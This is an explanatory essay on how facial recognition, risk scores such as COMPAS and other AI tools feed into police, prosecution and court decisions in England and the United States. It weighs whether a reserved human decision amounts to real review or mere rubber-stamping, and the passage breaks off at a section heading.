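# AI in police and court decisions when humans keep the final say only in name

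## How an AI output becomes a police or court decision

Police forces, prosecutors and courts use software to match faces, link records, estimate a person's risk of reoffending and draft reports. In most of these uses, a rule leaves the final decision to a human, such as the officer who makes the arrest, the prosecutor who brings the charge or the judge who rules on bail and sentence. Supporters see the human as the safeguard against the software's errors. Critics answer that the official often lacks the time, information or incentive to disagree, and that authority passes to the software despite the rule. Much of the dispute depends on when in a criminal case the output arrives and what the official who receives it can do with it.

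### One case from camera to sentence

Suppose a man takes £400 from the till of a shop in Reading and shoves the shopkeeper aside on his way out. A camera above the door records his face. This example follows the procedure of England and Wales in 2026.

The investigating officer sends a still from the footage to a specially trained colleague, who compares it with the custody photographs that police forces share in the Police National Database. According to a British government guide, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), the system lists the most similar images and the operator decides whether any of them is a match. The operator picks a photograph of Mark Dolan, whom the police arrested six years ago after a fight. The search includes Dolan because his photograph is in the database, even if nothing has previously connected him with the shop.

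The list also depends on a similarity threshold that is set nationally for every case, not by either officer. Face-matching software flags a pair of images only when their similarity passes this threshold, so lowering it gives operators more correct matches but also more innocent lookalikes. In 2024 the National Physical Laboratory, a British testing institute, found that the database's algorithm returned more false matches for some demographic groups at the setting then in use. The police raised the threshold, which removed some correct matches along with the false ones, and lowered it again in November 2024 after feedback from operations, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, a trade-press account of an official inspection.

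The investigating officer now has Dolan's name. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the inspection report's description of such results as "intelligence rather than evidence", and officers have to make further inquiries before they act on them. Under this lead-only rule, an AI output may start an inquiry but may not by itself justify an arrest, search or charge. The officer needs corroboration, meaning evidence for the same conclusion that does not come from the AI output. Looking again at the same two photographs does not provide it. A roadside camera recording of Dolan's car near the shop would help, as would a neighbour who knows him by name and saw him run out.

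Section 24 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allows a constable to arrest Dolan if there are reasonable grounds for suspecting him of the robbery and the arrest is necessary for one of the reasons in the Act. Reasonable suspicion is a low standard that a good match might meet alone, so much of Dolan's protection comes from the requirement to corroborate the match. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, found in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that less experienced investigators did not always understand this requirement. In January 2026 the police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, and held him for nearly ten hours after a face search wrongly linked him to a burglary suspect in Milton Keynes. Thames Valley Police said that its officers had made their own visual assessment first, according to Biometric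 Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*.

After the arrest, a custody officer decides whether to detain Dolan, and officers interview him and build a file. Software may transcribe the interview, summarise the file or score his risk of reoffending. For a robbery, a lawyer at the Crown Prosecution Service then decides on the charge. To charge him, the lawyer must find enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction and conclude that a prosecution serves the public interest.

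A court decides whether to grant bail. Under the Bail Act 1976 it starts from release and may refuse bail chiefly if there are substantial grounds for believing that Dolan would abscond, commit further offences or interfere with witnesses. The court may see a risk score at this stage, as many American courts do. At trial the jury must be sure of his guilt, which is the current English wording for proof beyond reasonable doubt. The face match will probably play no part because it does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but the prosecution's case may well consist of what the officers found by following it. If the jury convicts, a judge sets the sentence according to the seriousness of the offence and the national guidelines. There is no single threshold for the sentence, though the prosecution must prove to the criminal standard any disputed fact that would make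 it heavier. A probation officer's report may include a statistical estimate of reoffending.

American law similarly requires stronger evidence to convict than to arrest. Police need probable cause to arrest someone, which roughly means facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the suspect committed a crime. Prosecutors can usually charge on the same standard, but a conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

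The thresholds rise from one step to the next, but each official works largely from the file that the previous one built. In Dolan's case, the prosecutor has not seen the other faces on the operator's list, and the judge who refuses bail may not know that the list existed. An error at the first step can therefore reach later officials, who apply a stricter test but see fewer of the facts.

### What the software hands over

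Sorting the tools by what the official receives is useful, because two products with the same engineering can require quite different work from officials.

A person has to check an alert or a match by making a comparison. With live facial recognition, where a camera scans passers-by against a list of people the police are looking for, an officer on the street receives two images and decides whether they show the same person. This is harder than it seems, even with everything the officer needs on the screen, because the software selected the passer-by's face for its likeness to one on the list. The officer therefore has to distinguish between the people who are hardest to tell apart.

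Durham Constabulary in northern England introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending, while officers kept the decision on custody or rehabilitation. A custody officer cannot tell that a "moderate" score is wrong by looking at the suspect, because the score concerns the future and there is nothing yet to compare it with. The officer has to decide how much a pattern among past offenders should count for this person, and which facts the score already includes. An officer who raises a suspect's risk because of his criminal record counts the record twice if the tool has already done the same.

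A recommendation such as "detain" goes further than a score such as "high risk" because it includes a judgment about how much risk justifies locking someone up. The tool's designers make that judgment in advance. An official who departs from the recommendation usually has to explain why, while one who agrees does not. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that operators may hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right.

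Some software searches case files, phone data, plate-reader logs and body-camera footage for links between records. The official has to trace each link back to the records behind it and ask what else could explain them. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, expects police to ask such systems for the most likely suspect and then work backwards to see whether the answer holds. He told the news service Stateline, in The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*, that investigators have never before started with an answer. In fact, a hit on a DNA or fingerprint database also begins with a name, but a name drawn from pooled records may rest on dozens of weak associations rather than one mark that an examiner can check against one finger. The EU's AI Act places several kinds of police AI in a high-risk class with a duty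 of human oversight. *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* finds that software for analysing large bodies of investigative data mostly falls outside that class, although the European Commission's first proposal had included it.

Drafted text is the easiest AI output to overlook. Mark43, an American company that sells software to public safety agencies, offers one tool that drafts police reports from dispatch records and body-camera footage and another that summarises cases for investigators and supervisors. The officer must check the draft against memory and notice what is missing as well as what is wrong. The draft contains nothing like a verdict that the officer could overrule. Once the officer signs it, it becomes the officer's account, and prosecutors and judges read it that way.

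### How common the tools are in 2026

All police forces in England and Wales use retrospective facial recognition, the kind of search that produced Dolan's name. They make more than 300,000 search requests a year, up from about 250,000 in 2024. Between April 2025 and March 2026, two forces made over 25,000 requests, while several made fewer than a thousand. At least 13 forces had used live facial recognition by December 2025. London's Metropolitan Police reported scanning 4.2 million faces and making more than 1,100 arrests in a year, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. In the rail trial, the British Transport Police scanned over 500,000 faces in six months and received one alert, which was false. The arrest totals come from the forces themselves. The government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions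 that result from live facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

American figures are less reliable. Police1's *Artificial intelligence has arrived* summarises a 2026 survey of 758 readers of a police trade site, in which 40% said their agency was experimenting with AI and 23% said it had built AI into its workflows. People who answer such a survey probably work in agencies that are keener on AI than most. The same caution applies to a roundtable that Microsoft hosted in April 2026 for a little more than a dozen agencies. Police1's *Why police agencies need an AI adoption strategy, not just AI tools* reports that 83% had formally deployed at least one AI tool and 44% had given no AI-specific training. Mark43 reports a lower share, with dozens of its more than 300 client agencies using, testing or evaluating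 its AI features. None of these figures covers prosecutors or courts.

### The terms of the dispute

All five kinds of output are *decision support* as long as they inform a human decision and have no legal effect of their own. The face match may inform Dolan's arrest, but a constable makes it. The arrest is a *reserved decision*, one that a rule assigns to a human official even though it may rest on a software output. The rule can be strong, like the statute that gives a constable the power of arrest, or weak, like the practice of having an operator and then an investigator check each match, which rests mainly on guidance and training. In November 2026 the British government announced in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) that it intends to give police use of such technology a basis in statute.

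Under data protection law, a *solely automated decision* is one that has a legal or similarly serious effect and is made without meaningful human involvement. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits such decisions, with exceptions, and a parallel directive restricts them in law enforcement. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, explains that under the official guidelines, a decision still counts as solely automated if a person merely accepts the output. *Meaningful human involvement* requires someone who has the authority, competence and information to change the result, and who considers the case.

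*Nominal review* is human approval given without the time, information, competence or authority needed to reach a different result. It concerns the official's circumstances, whereas *automation bias* is a tendency in the official's thinking to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Either can occur without the other. A custody officer with ample time and a full file may still defer to a score, and a sceptical officer with only ninety seconds may have no means of acting on the doubt. How often officials defer is disputed, and *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, finds that risk scores have at most a very modest effect.

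Officials can also formally keep the final decision while an earlier automated step determines much of it. From 2015 to 2020, the British Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and gave some of them closer scrutiny than others. When two organisations challenged it in court, the Home Office answered that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". This accurately described the last step, but applicants marked as high risk still faced a different procedure from other applicants. EDPS concludes from such cases that where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume that the process is automated and supervise it accordingly.

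### Three kinds of opacity

An official who is to disagree with an output needs to know something about it, and that knowledge can be missing for different reasons.

Trade secrecy is one reason a court may not know how a tool produced its score. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence although the maker of COMPAS, a risk score in the pre-sentence report, would not disclose how it weighed its factors. The company had this information, and a court order or a purchasing contract could require the company to disclose it.

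Disclosing how a technically complex algorithm works does little to explain its results. A face-matching algorithm learns from huge numbers of images, and even an engineer with full access to it may be unable to explain in usable terms why it matched two faces. Testing can partly make up for this. The National Physical Laboratory measured how often the British algorithms err, and for whom, without having to explain any single match. An officer can use an error rate as a doctor uses the error rate of a blood test, without understanding the chemistry.

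In the third kind of ignorance, an official does not know that AI played any part. American police agencies often acquire AI as part of report-writing tools, camera systems and records platforms that they buy for other reasons. In Britain, the anti-surveillance campaign group Big Brother Watch reads the 2026 inspection as showing that people could become suspects with no record of why. The group is not neutral, but the inspectors did find that forces kept inconsistent records of their searches. A log entry kept with the case file would cure this ignorance without any scientific advance. The ignorance also blocks the other remedies, because a defence lawyer who does not know that a tool exists will not demand its error rate or ask a judge to order disclosure.

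### What it takes for a human to decide

When a rule assigns a decision to a human, whether that person has actually made it depends on both the person and the conditions of the work. A signature is not enough to show that they have. They don't need to disagree with the AI, since an official who accepts a hundred correct outputs after proper thought has made a hundred decisions. The *override rate*, the share of outputs from which the human decision departs, therefore cannot by itself establish whether officials are making the decisions.

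*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out two conditions that come closer. The system's behaviour must respond to the human's reasons, which the book calls tracking, and it must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. For the arrest in Reading, this means asking whether the constable had anything to hand that could have shown the match was wrong, if it was, and whether he or she had the time to look and the authority to leave Dolan alone.

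## The view that a reserved human decision is enough

Many people who run courts, police forces and prosecutors' offices accept AI in criminal cases as long as a named official reviews the output and takes responsibility for the result. They expect the software to make errors and trust the official to catch them, much as a judge is supposed to catch a junior assistant's errors.

### What officials have to do

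In October 2026 Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, set out the judiciary's position. Judges may use AI to support their work, but it must not determine the outcome of a case or "displace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion", according to Legal Cheek, a legal news site. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary applies its more detailed guidance to clerks, judicial assistants and legal advisers as well as judges.

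The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, takes a similar line in *Deciding when to use AI* (2025). It tells forces that a human makes the decision on the AI's advice, "aware of its risks and limitations". It expects much more than a signature, since the relevant staff should also be able to assess the system's reasoning, reliability and fairness. The College suggests that forces with little experience of AI consider starting away from the front line, for example with software that blacks out personal data in documents.

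In February 2026, Sir Brian Leveson's *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* proposed using AI at many stages of a case. The British government had asked Leveson, a retired senior judge, how to reduce delays. He wants software to support charging decisions, help schedule hearings and summarise the lists of material that prosecutors must consider disclosing to the defence. Legal Cheek quotes him as saying that it should serve "solely to augment rather than replace human decision-making". He also warns against tools that forecast future outcomes because their potential for bias is too great.

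In Utah, Salt Lake County District Attorney Sim Gill says his office "is not surrendering its judgment to technology". According to KSL's *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence*, his prosecutors use AI to search body-camera footage and find relevant cases, but not to write court motions or make substantive legal decisions. A German bill would also reserve decisions for humans.

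These officials agree on who decides but not on which outputs may inform the decision. Leveson's warning would cover risk scores, for example.

### Why they think it is enough

One argument for this view is that a human official can be held responsible for the decision. If the police arrest Mark Dolan for the robbery in Reading, he can demand to know why the constable suspected him, and a court can rule on the answer. He can also complain about the constable or sue the force. None of this works against software. Officials who expect to answer for their mistakes also have a reason to look for them. Lord Justice Birss used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023 and said he was taking "full personal responsibility" for what he put in it.

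Supporters add that officials have always depended on help while still making the decisions themselves. Clerks research the law for judges, experts interpret injuries and bloodstains, and informants tell detectives where to look. EIN, an immigration law network, reports that Sir Geoffrey Vos, then head of civil justice in England and Wales, compared AI to a chain saw or a helicopter, very useful in the right hands and dangerous in the wrong ones.

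The record of officials working without AI is also a reason to use it. In the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the majority complained that officials throughout criminal justice make decisions without any tested facts. Judges had often relied on intuition, and correctional officers on habit, to decide whether an offender needed treatment and how long supervision should last. An imperfect risk score may improve on that, though it may also bring its own bias. The court cited an analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Florida by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that the risk score COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher-risk far more often than white ones. The company behind COMPAS disputed the analysis.

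Finally, delay harms people too. The Crown Court, which hears the most serious cases in England and Wales, had nearly 80,000 open cases in September 2025, more than twice as many as in 2019. The worst-affected courts were scheduling trials into 2030. Leveson reports that victims are withdrawing because they want to get on with their lives. Digital evidence adds to the workload. Gill points out that if five officers attend an incident for 45 minutes, their cameras record nearly four hours of video. Leveson warned that prosecutors face "disaster" if they cannot learn to process digital evidence with AI, according to Law360's *Leveson Warns Justice System Faces Disaster Without AI* (2026).

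The backlog is a good reason to try new tools, but that doesn't mean any particular tool will shorten it. Leveson himself names chronic underfunding as the most significant cause of the backlog.

### State v. Loomis

The best-known court test of this view arose from a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges, but the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

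The judge received a pre-sentence report with a COMPAS assessment attached. The company Northpointe had designed COMPAS to help corrections staff place, supervise and treat offenders. The software uses an offender's criminal file and an interview to compare him with a larger group, and rates three risks from one to ten: misconduct before trial, any reoffending and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three.

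The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless urged the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled six years in confinement and five under supervision.

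Loomis argued that this use of COMPAS violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but he could not check how Northpointe's secret method had turned his answers into scores. The court replied that he could check the answers themselves. The report listed 21 of them, including 12 previous arrests, and he had the same copy as the judge. This addresses only part of his objection, because accurate answers can still produce a poor score if the software weighs them badly.

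He also claimed a right to a sentence based on his own case rather than on statistics about other people. The court accepted that COMPAS can identify high-risk groups but not high-risk individuals. Someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision will score medium or high for violence even without a violent offence. A sentence determined by the score would therefore raise a due process problem. But Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with such tools in about 10% of cases, where the tool missed something relevant. The court expected judges to use the same discretion.

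Loomis also objected that the tool took account of his sex. The court held that this made the scores more accurate and that he had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

The court ruled against him 7–0, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender notes in *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), but it limited what judges may do with the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score may help a judge decide whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, but it may not be the determinative factor. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS assessment has to carry these limits and warn the judge in writing that:

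- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk people;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high-risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
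- Northpointe developed the tool for corrections decisions, not for sentencing.

The judge who sentenced Loomis had not seen most of these warnings. The court upheld the sentence because the judge had kept his discretion and, in its view, had used it. He said at a later hearing that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS, and the court concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that a judge may *consider* COMPAS along with other factors but may not *rely* on it for the sentence.

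The law journal article *Algorithmic Injustice* argues that the court failed to protect Loomis's rights. Given his lawyer's concession, the result is hard to fault. The test is more troubling, because the main evidence that the score had not decided the sentence was the judge's own statement, made after Loomis had challenged it. The judge may have been sincere, but a judge who has seen a score cannot easily know what he would have done without it. He also said he had used COMPAS to corroborate his findings. According to Northpointe's guide, however, the scores depend largely on criminal history, which he had already counted. The score therefore gave him little independent confirmation, just as looking at the same photograph again would do little to confirm a face match in Dolan's case.

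The court's reasons also conflict. It welcomed COMPAS because more complete information should lead to better sentences, but it upheld this sentence because the information had not changed it. COMPAS can improve sentences only if it sometimes changes them, and an appeal court then needs a way to tell a judge who weighed the score from one who deferred to it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined the majority opinion, would have gone further and required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. An appeal court could then examine that discussion, though a judge could learn to recite the warnings and follow the score anyway.

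### Clerks, experts and informants

Officials can question human assistants, which weakens the comparison between those assistants and AI. A judge who doubts a clerk's note can ask the clerk why it leaves out a case and request more research. A lawyer can cross-examine an expert, and many American courts require the expert's method to pass a reliability test, named after the case *Daubert*, before a jury hears the testimony. Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail this test. The court did not decide the point, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing in Wisconsin.

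At the hearing, the justices repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused. Abrahamson called the refusal a mistake and wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get".

When a judge asks a chatbot for its reasons, it generates new text that does not necessarily describe how it produced its first output. The clerk may not be much help either if the note came from a chatbot and the clerk did not check it, which is presumably one reason the English guidance covers clerks.

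Informants are a closer comparison for a face match. A detective often cannot find out how an informant knows something or whether the informant has a grudge, so the police treat a tip as a lead and look for independent evidence. If this comparison is right, it supports treating a face match the same way, rather than letting an official approve it after looking at it carefully.

Software is easier to test than a clerk. Testers can run it on thousands of cases with known answers, or change one fact about a defendant and see how the score changes. But this requires the supplier's cooperation, and it produces an error rate for the tool as a whole, while the judge has to decide about one person. A flaw in software can also affect more cases than a careless clerk who works for one judge. Wisconsin chose COMPAS for its corrections staff statewide in 2012, so a flaw in the tool could recur in every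 county. PROBabLE Futures' *Consultation Response to Sir Brian Levesons Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2025), written by academics who study AI in criminal justice, warns of serious knock-on effects from inaccurate outputs and recommends exercises such as mock trials before AI evidence becomes common.

### Whether the official can tell that an output is wrong

A reserved decision protects people from bad outputs only if the official can recognise them and then acts on their doubts. Birss's own uses of AI meet the first condition well. In 2023 he gave ChatGPT a task he was about to do himself, and said he knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. According to New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026), he explained in April 2026 that judges write a judgment as normal, then use AI to suggest changes that hide people's identities, and can accept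 or ignore the suggestions. He also uploads his finished judgments to the judiciary's secure chatbot to check for inconsistencies. Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026) reports that the tool is not always correct, but a judge who has just written the judgment is well placed to notice its mistakes.

In all these examples the judge has done the thinking, or could easily do it, before the AI produces anything. But police and prosecutors often want AI because they lack the time or ability to do the task themselves. When software finds the important moments in four hours of video, Gill's prosecutors watch only those moments. They will notice a false alarm but not a moment that the software missed, which may be the one that helps the defence.

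Human review becomes harder as the amount of material grows. In 2024 Avon and Somerset Police tried a system called Soze, which sifted the evidence in 27 complex cases in 30 hours. A human would have needed over 80 years, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *United Kingdom*, an Oxford survey of AI in criminal justice. If that estimate is even roughly right, no officer could repeat the search to check what Soze overlooked. Supporters can fairly answer that the realistic alternative is a hurried human search, which also misses things. AI may well do better. But that improvement would come from the software's accuracy, and the officer's approval would add little protection against what the software left out.

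Interpreting is an even clearer case. Yates (2026), in *Reviewing The Leveson Review Part II*, notes that Leveson's own sources put the accuracy of current AI translation at 80% for Spanish, 57% for Vietnamese and as low as 6% for some other languages. A judge who speaks no Vietnamese cannot tell if the software has turned a denial into an admission. Leveson wants a pilot first and would keep AI interpreting out of trials and sentencing hearings, which makes more sense than asking the judge to check the translation.

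The backlog also makes it harder for officials to act on their doubts. Careful review takes time, and saving time is the main reason for buying the software. If managers use the saved hours to give each prosecutor more cases, little of that time will go into checking. Leveson reports that the Crown Prosecution Service is under pressure and that newer police recruits have less investigative expertise. The places that most need the tools may therefore also have the fewest people able to correct the tools' mistakes.

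Supporters could make their claim easier to test by predicting how often officials will disagree with the algorithm. Wisconsin's 10% is a rare example of such a prediction, but it doesn't measure how often officials actually disagreed. In 2022 a House of Lords committee called for research into how predictive algorithms affect decisions and when meaningful human involvement is most likely, according to AIhub's *New technologies in the justice system* (2022). Researchers have since compared many judges' decisions with the scores they saw. This is better evidence than asking a judge, after an appeal has begun, whether the score made any difference.

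## The view that authority moves to the software anyway

Critics of the reserved decision argue that an official can follow the rule and sign every decision while the software determines most of the results. They don't usually accuse officials of breaking the rule. Some are academics who distrust government algorithms. Others are senior judges, whose doubts are harder to dismiss because they expect the courts to use more AI.

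Ben Green, an American researcher, made one of the best-known versions of the argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He wrote that such policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He also claimed that the policies do harm, because an agency that can point to a human reviewer can more easily adopt a flawed algorithm and escape responsibility for the results. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) takes up this second claim.

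For this to happen often, competent and honest officials must have some reason to go along with wrong outputs. Critics suggest several reasons, some more convincing than others.

### The first answer and the two-minute check

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to estimate close to that number, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65, although the wheel had no bearing on the question.

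A risk score is somewhat relevant, so it makes sense for officers to adjust their judgment towards it, but it is hard to know how far. Suppose a custody officer sees that Mark Dolan, the suspect in the Reading robbery, has a "high" score. She looks through his file for the reason and finds an arrest from six years ago, which seems more serious than it would have if she had read the file first. She then concludes that the file supports the score, even though the score influenced how she read it.

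AI-written text can have the same effect. Dame Victoria Sharp, then one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, warned in a 2026 lecture that AI may give a judge "an attractive formulation which subtly narrows the judge's own analysis" (reported in Rozenberg, *Intelligence v Independence*). For example, if a summary lists two issues, the judge may think hard about both and never consider a third.

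It would help if officials formed a view before they saw the output, and Wilson and colleagues include the order of human and machine contributions among the choices designers must make. A judge could decide on bail before opening the risk score, but a constable has no suspect to form a view about until the software returns a face match.

Heavy workloads make even officials who are immune to anchoring defer to the software. If software sends an officer 240 alerts in an eight-hour shift, she has two minutes for each, without breaks. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can check 48 of them and has no time for the other 192. She may know that some of the 192 are wrong. Training her to resist automation bias would not help, because she would still lack the time to check them.

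Sir Geoffrey Vos made the same point about judges in August 2026, while still head of civil justice. If a judge has 1,000 decisions to approve, he said, "economic and time pressures will inevitably lead to judicial approval of the machine's recommendations". He does not oppose AI, and Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026) reports that he expects people to accept machine-made decisions in small disputes. "Inevitably" may be too strong, because a court could cap the number of recommendations each judge handles, though it would then lose much of the saving it bought the software for.

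### When only disagreement needs a reason

The design of a form can also push officials towards agreement. The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, or IPIC, to recommend what immigration enforcement staff should consider next. A member of staff accepts or rejects each recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International obtained some documents about the tool, including training materials, after a year of requests.

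According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation from the software, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one.

A caseworker may have a slight doubt about a recommendation, perhaps because the address on the record looks old. If he accepts the recommendation, he can move on to the next case and nobody will ask about the address. If he rejects it, he has to explain his doubt to a manager's satisfaction, and he may need to investigate first. With a backlog waiting, he will probably reject it only when he is fairly sure. Many slight doubts will be mistaken, but some will be correct. Privacy International says the Home Office has already listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status.

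The rule on changing decisions adds to the pressure. A caseworker who rejects the recommendation has longer to change the decision than one who accepts it.

The Home Office gives a different account of the tool. It told Britain's information regulator, the ICO, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptance or rejection. It also said that staff who accept a recommendation must still enter the action in another system before anything happens. The ICO accepted this account in its *Decision notice* (2024), but the case was about whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its documents under freedom of information law. The ICO did not examine how carefully staff review recommendations.

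The two sides also disagree about what IPIC does. Privacy International says the training materials refer to deportations and bail conditions. The Home Office says the tool recommends only which case a caseworker should deal with first, and never whether to grant or refuse bail. It adds that IPIC is "not trained", meaning it follows rules that staff wrote instead of learning patterns from data. If so, one-sided justification can arise with quite simple software.

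In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the regulator that IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses in electronic monitoring, break data protection law. According to Privacy International, lawyers for migrants supported the complaint and said that officials sometimes accept IPIC recommendations without giving any reasons. This is unsurprising, because the form doesn't ask for reasons. It does not prove that the officials failed to think, since the file doesn't show whether they spent ten seconds or an hour on a decision. Privacy International also doesn't report how often officials reject recommendations, so the evidence here concerns the tool's design and not its effect.

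Requiring officials to explain why they reject a tool's recommendation is reasonable. It discourages them from ignoring the tool out of habit or prejudice, and the explanations may reveal faults in its rules. But this does not justify letting officials accept recommendations without explanation. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court instead required judges who consider a COMPAS score to explain which other factors support the sentence.

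### Blame

If a judge releases a defendant whom the software rated high-risk and he attacks someone, the file will show that she ignored a warning. If she detains him, nobody will ever know whether he would have been harmless. A cautious judge therefore has a reason to follow a high score even when she doubts it.

A judge has much less reason to follow a low risk score than a high one, since detaining a low-risk defendant rarely gets her into trouble. If fear of blame influences decisions, officials should follow high scores more often than low ones, and researchers can look for that pattern in court records. Without such evidence, this explanation is a plausible guess about incentives.

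In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame for something he had little control over, and the technology keeps its reputation. After the wrongful arrest of Alvi Choudhury, Thames Valley Police said that its officers had made their own visual assessment of the match. This may well be true, but it also attributes the mistake to the officers, who had no say in the choice of software or its settings.

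Elish's argument is hard to reconcile with the first one. If officials get the blame for following bad outputs, they have a reason to check them, just as supporters of the reserved decision say. Fear of blame leads to deference only when overriding the software is riskier for the official than following it. That is probably true of bail, but it is less clear for arrests, where someone wrongly arrested knows about the mistake and can sue.

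### Loss of skill

In a speech to a conference on AI and the legal profession, Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, warned of a slower change (Legal Cheek, *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice*, 2026). He said junior lawyers read 50 cases and gradually learn which ones matter, or draft a note and learn from a more experienced colleague's criticism. If software takes over these tasks, firms may save money now but later find that their senior lawyers can't check its work.

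He fears the same for judges. In a report on what appears to be the same speech, the Bulgarian news site Actualno says he warned that judges who stop researching, analysing and writing will lose their critical abilities, and that the human in the loop could gradually become a rubber stamp.

In his view, better software increases the danger, because people stop questioning a machine that is usually right. A reviewer who finds an error in every fifth output has a reason to stay alert. If only one output in a thousand is wrong, she may approve correct ones for months before seeing a wrong one, and by then she may have forgotten how to do the task herself. But there would be far fewer errors, so defendants as a group could be better off even if she missed them all.

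Sales suggests training some lawyers without AI and investing more in those who will have to scrutinise it. He doesn't oppose AI in the courts, and he might accept automated decisions in low-value civil disputes, especially if both sides agree. His warning is a prediction based on how lawyers have learned until now, since there is not yet a generation of senior judges who trained with AI to examine.

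Reviewers may lose track of a case much sooner than they lose their skills. Wilson and colleagues cite older research on aircraft and other complex systems, where automation sent information to the machine instead of the operator, who could then lose awareness of the situation. A prosecutor who has read only a summary has a similar problem when she must judge whether the summary is right.

### The people and patterns an official never sees

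An official can at least disagree with an output that reaches her. Software that selects cases also determines what doesn't reach her.

Suppose a program searches 10,000 records and gives a detective 50 names. She looks into all of them and rejects 25. No human considered the 9,950 people the program set aside, even though her 50% override rate seems to show a very independent mind. If the offender is among the 9,950, careful work on the 50 will not find him.

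In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that AI systems exercise authority before the final decision because they help define what the decision is about, for instance by turning risk into a probability. The paper is mainly about careers and other life choices, but the point applies to policing. A detective who asks for the "highest-risk" names gets those who rank highest under the designers' definition of risk, which may differ from hers.

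In *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall* ("The State as a Digital Vassal"), the German legal scholar Janique Brüning (2026) makes a similar argument about software that connects and analyses police data. She discusses a government bill that would provide a legal framework for platforms such as Gotham, made by the American company Palantir. Several German states already use such platforms. She argues that the technology increasingly helps determine which patterns count as suspicious and which investigations follow. If a platform flags someone because he phoned two suspects and parked near a warehouse, an analyst can confirm that the call and parking records are accurate without asking why that combination should make anyone a suspect.

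By the Home Office's account, IPIC works partly in this way. The department told the regulator that the tool saves staff from searching for the next record to consider and returns results in order of priority. It offered this as evidence that IPIC doesn't decide anyone's case. But a person at the top of the list may face enforcement action a year earlier than someone in the same circumstances further down.

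The Home Office reasonably answers that staff consider the same factors whether they use IPIC or work by hand. Somebody always had to choose which case came first. Police sergeants did it from experience and rumour long before they had software, and they rarely wrote down their reasons. IPIC's rules are at least written down, but the Home Office withholds some of them, saying that migrants could use them to evade enforcement. The people whom IPIC selects therefore can't easily challenge the selection.

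### How a lead becomes a reason to arrest

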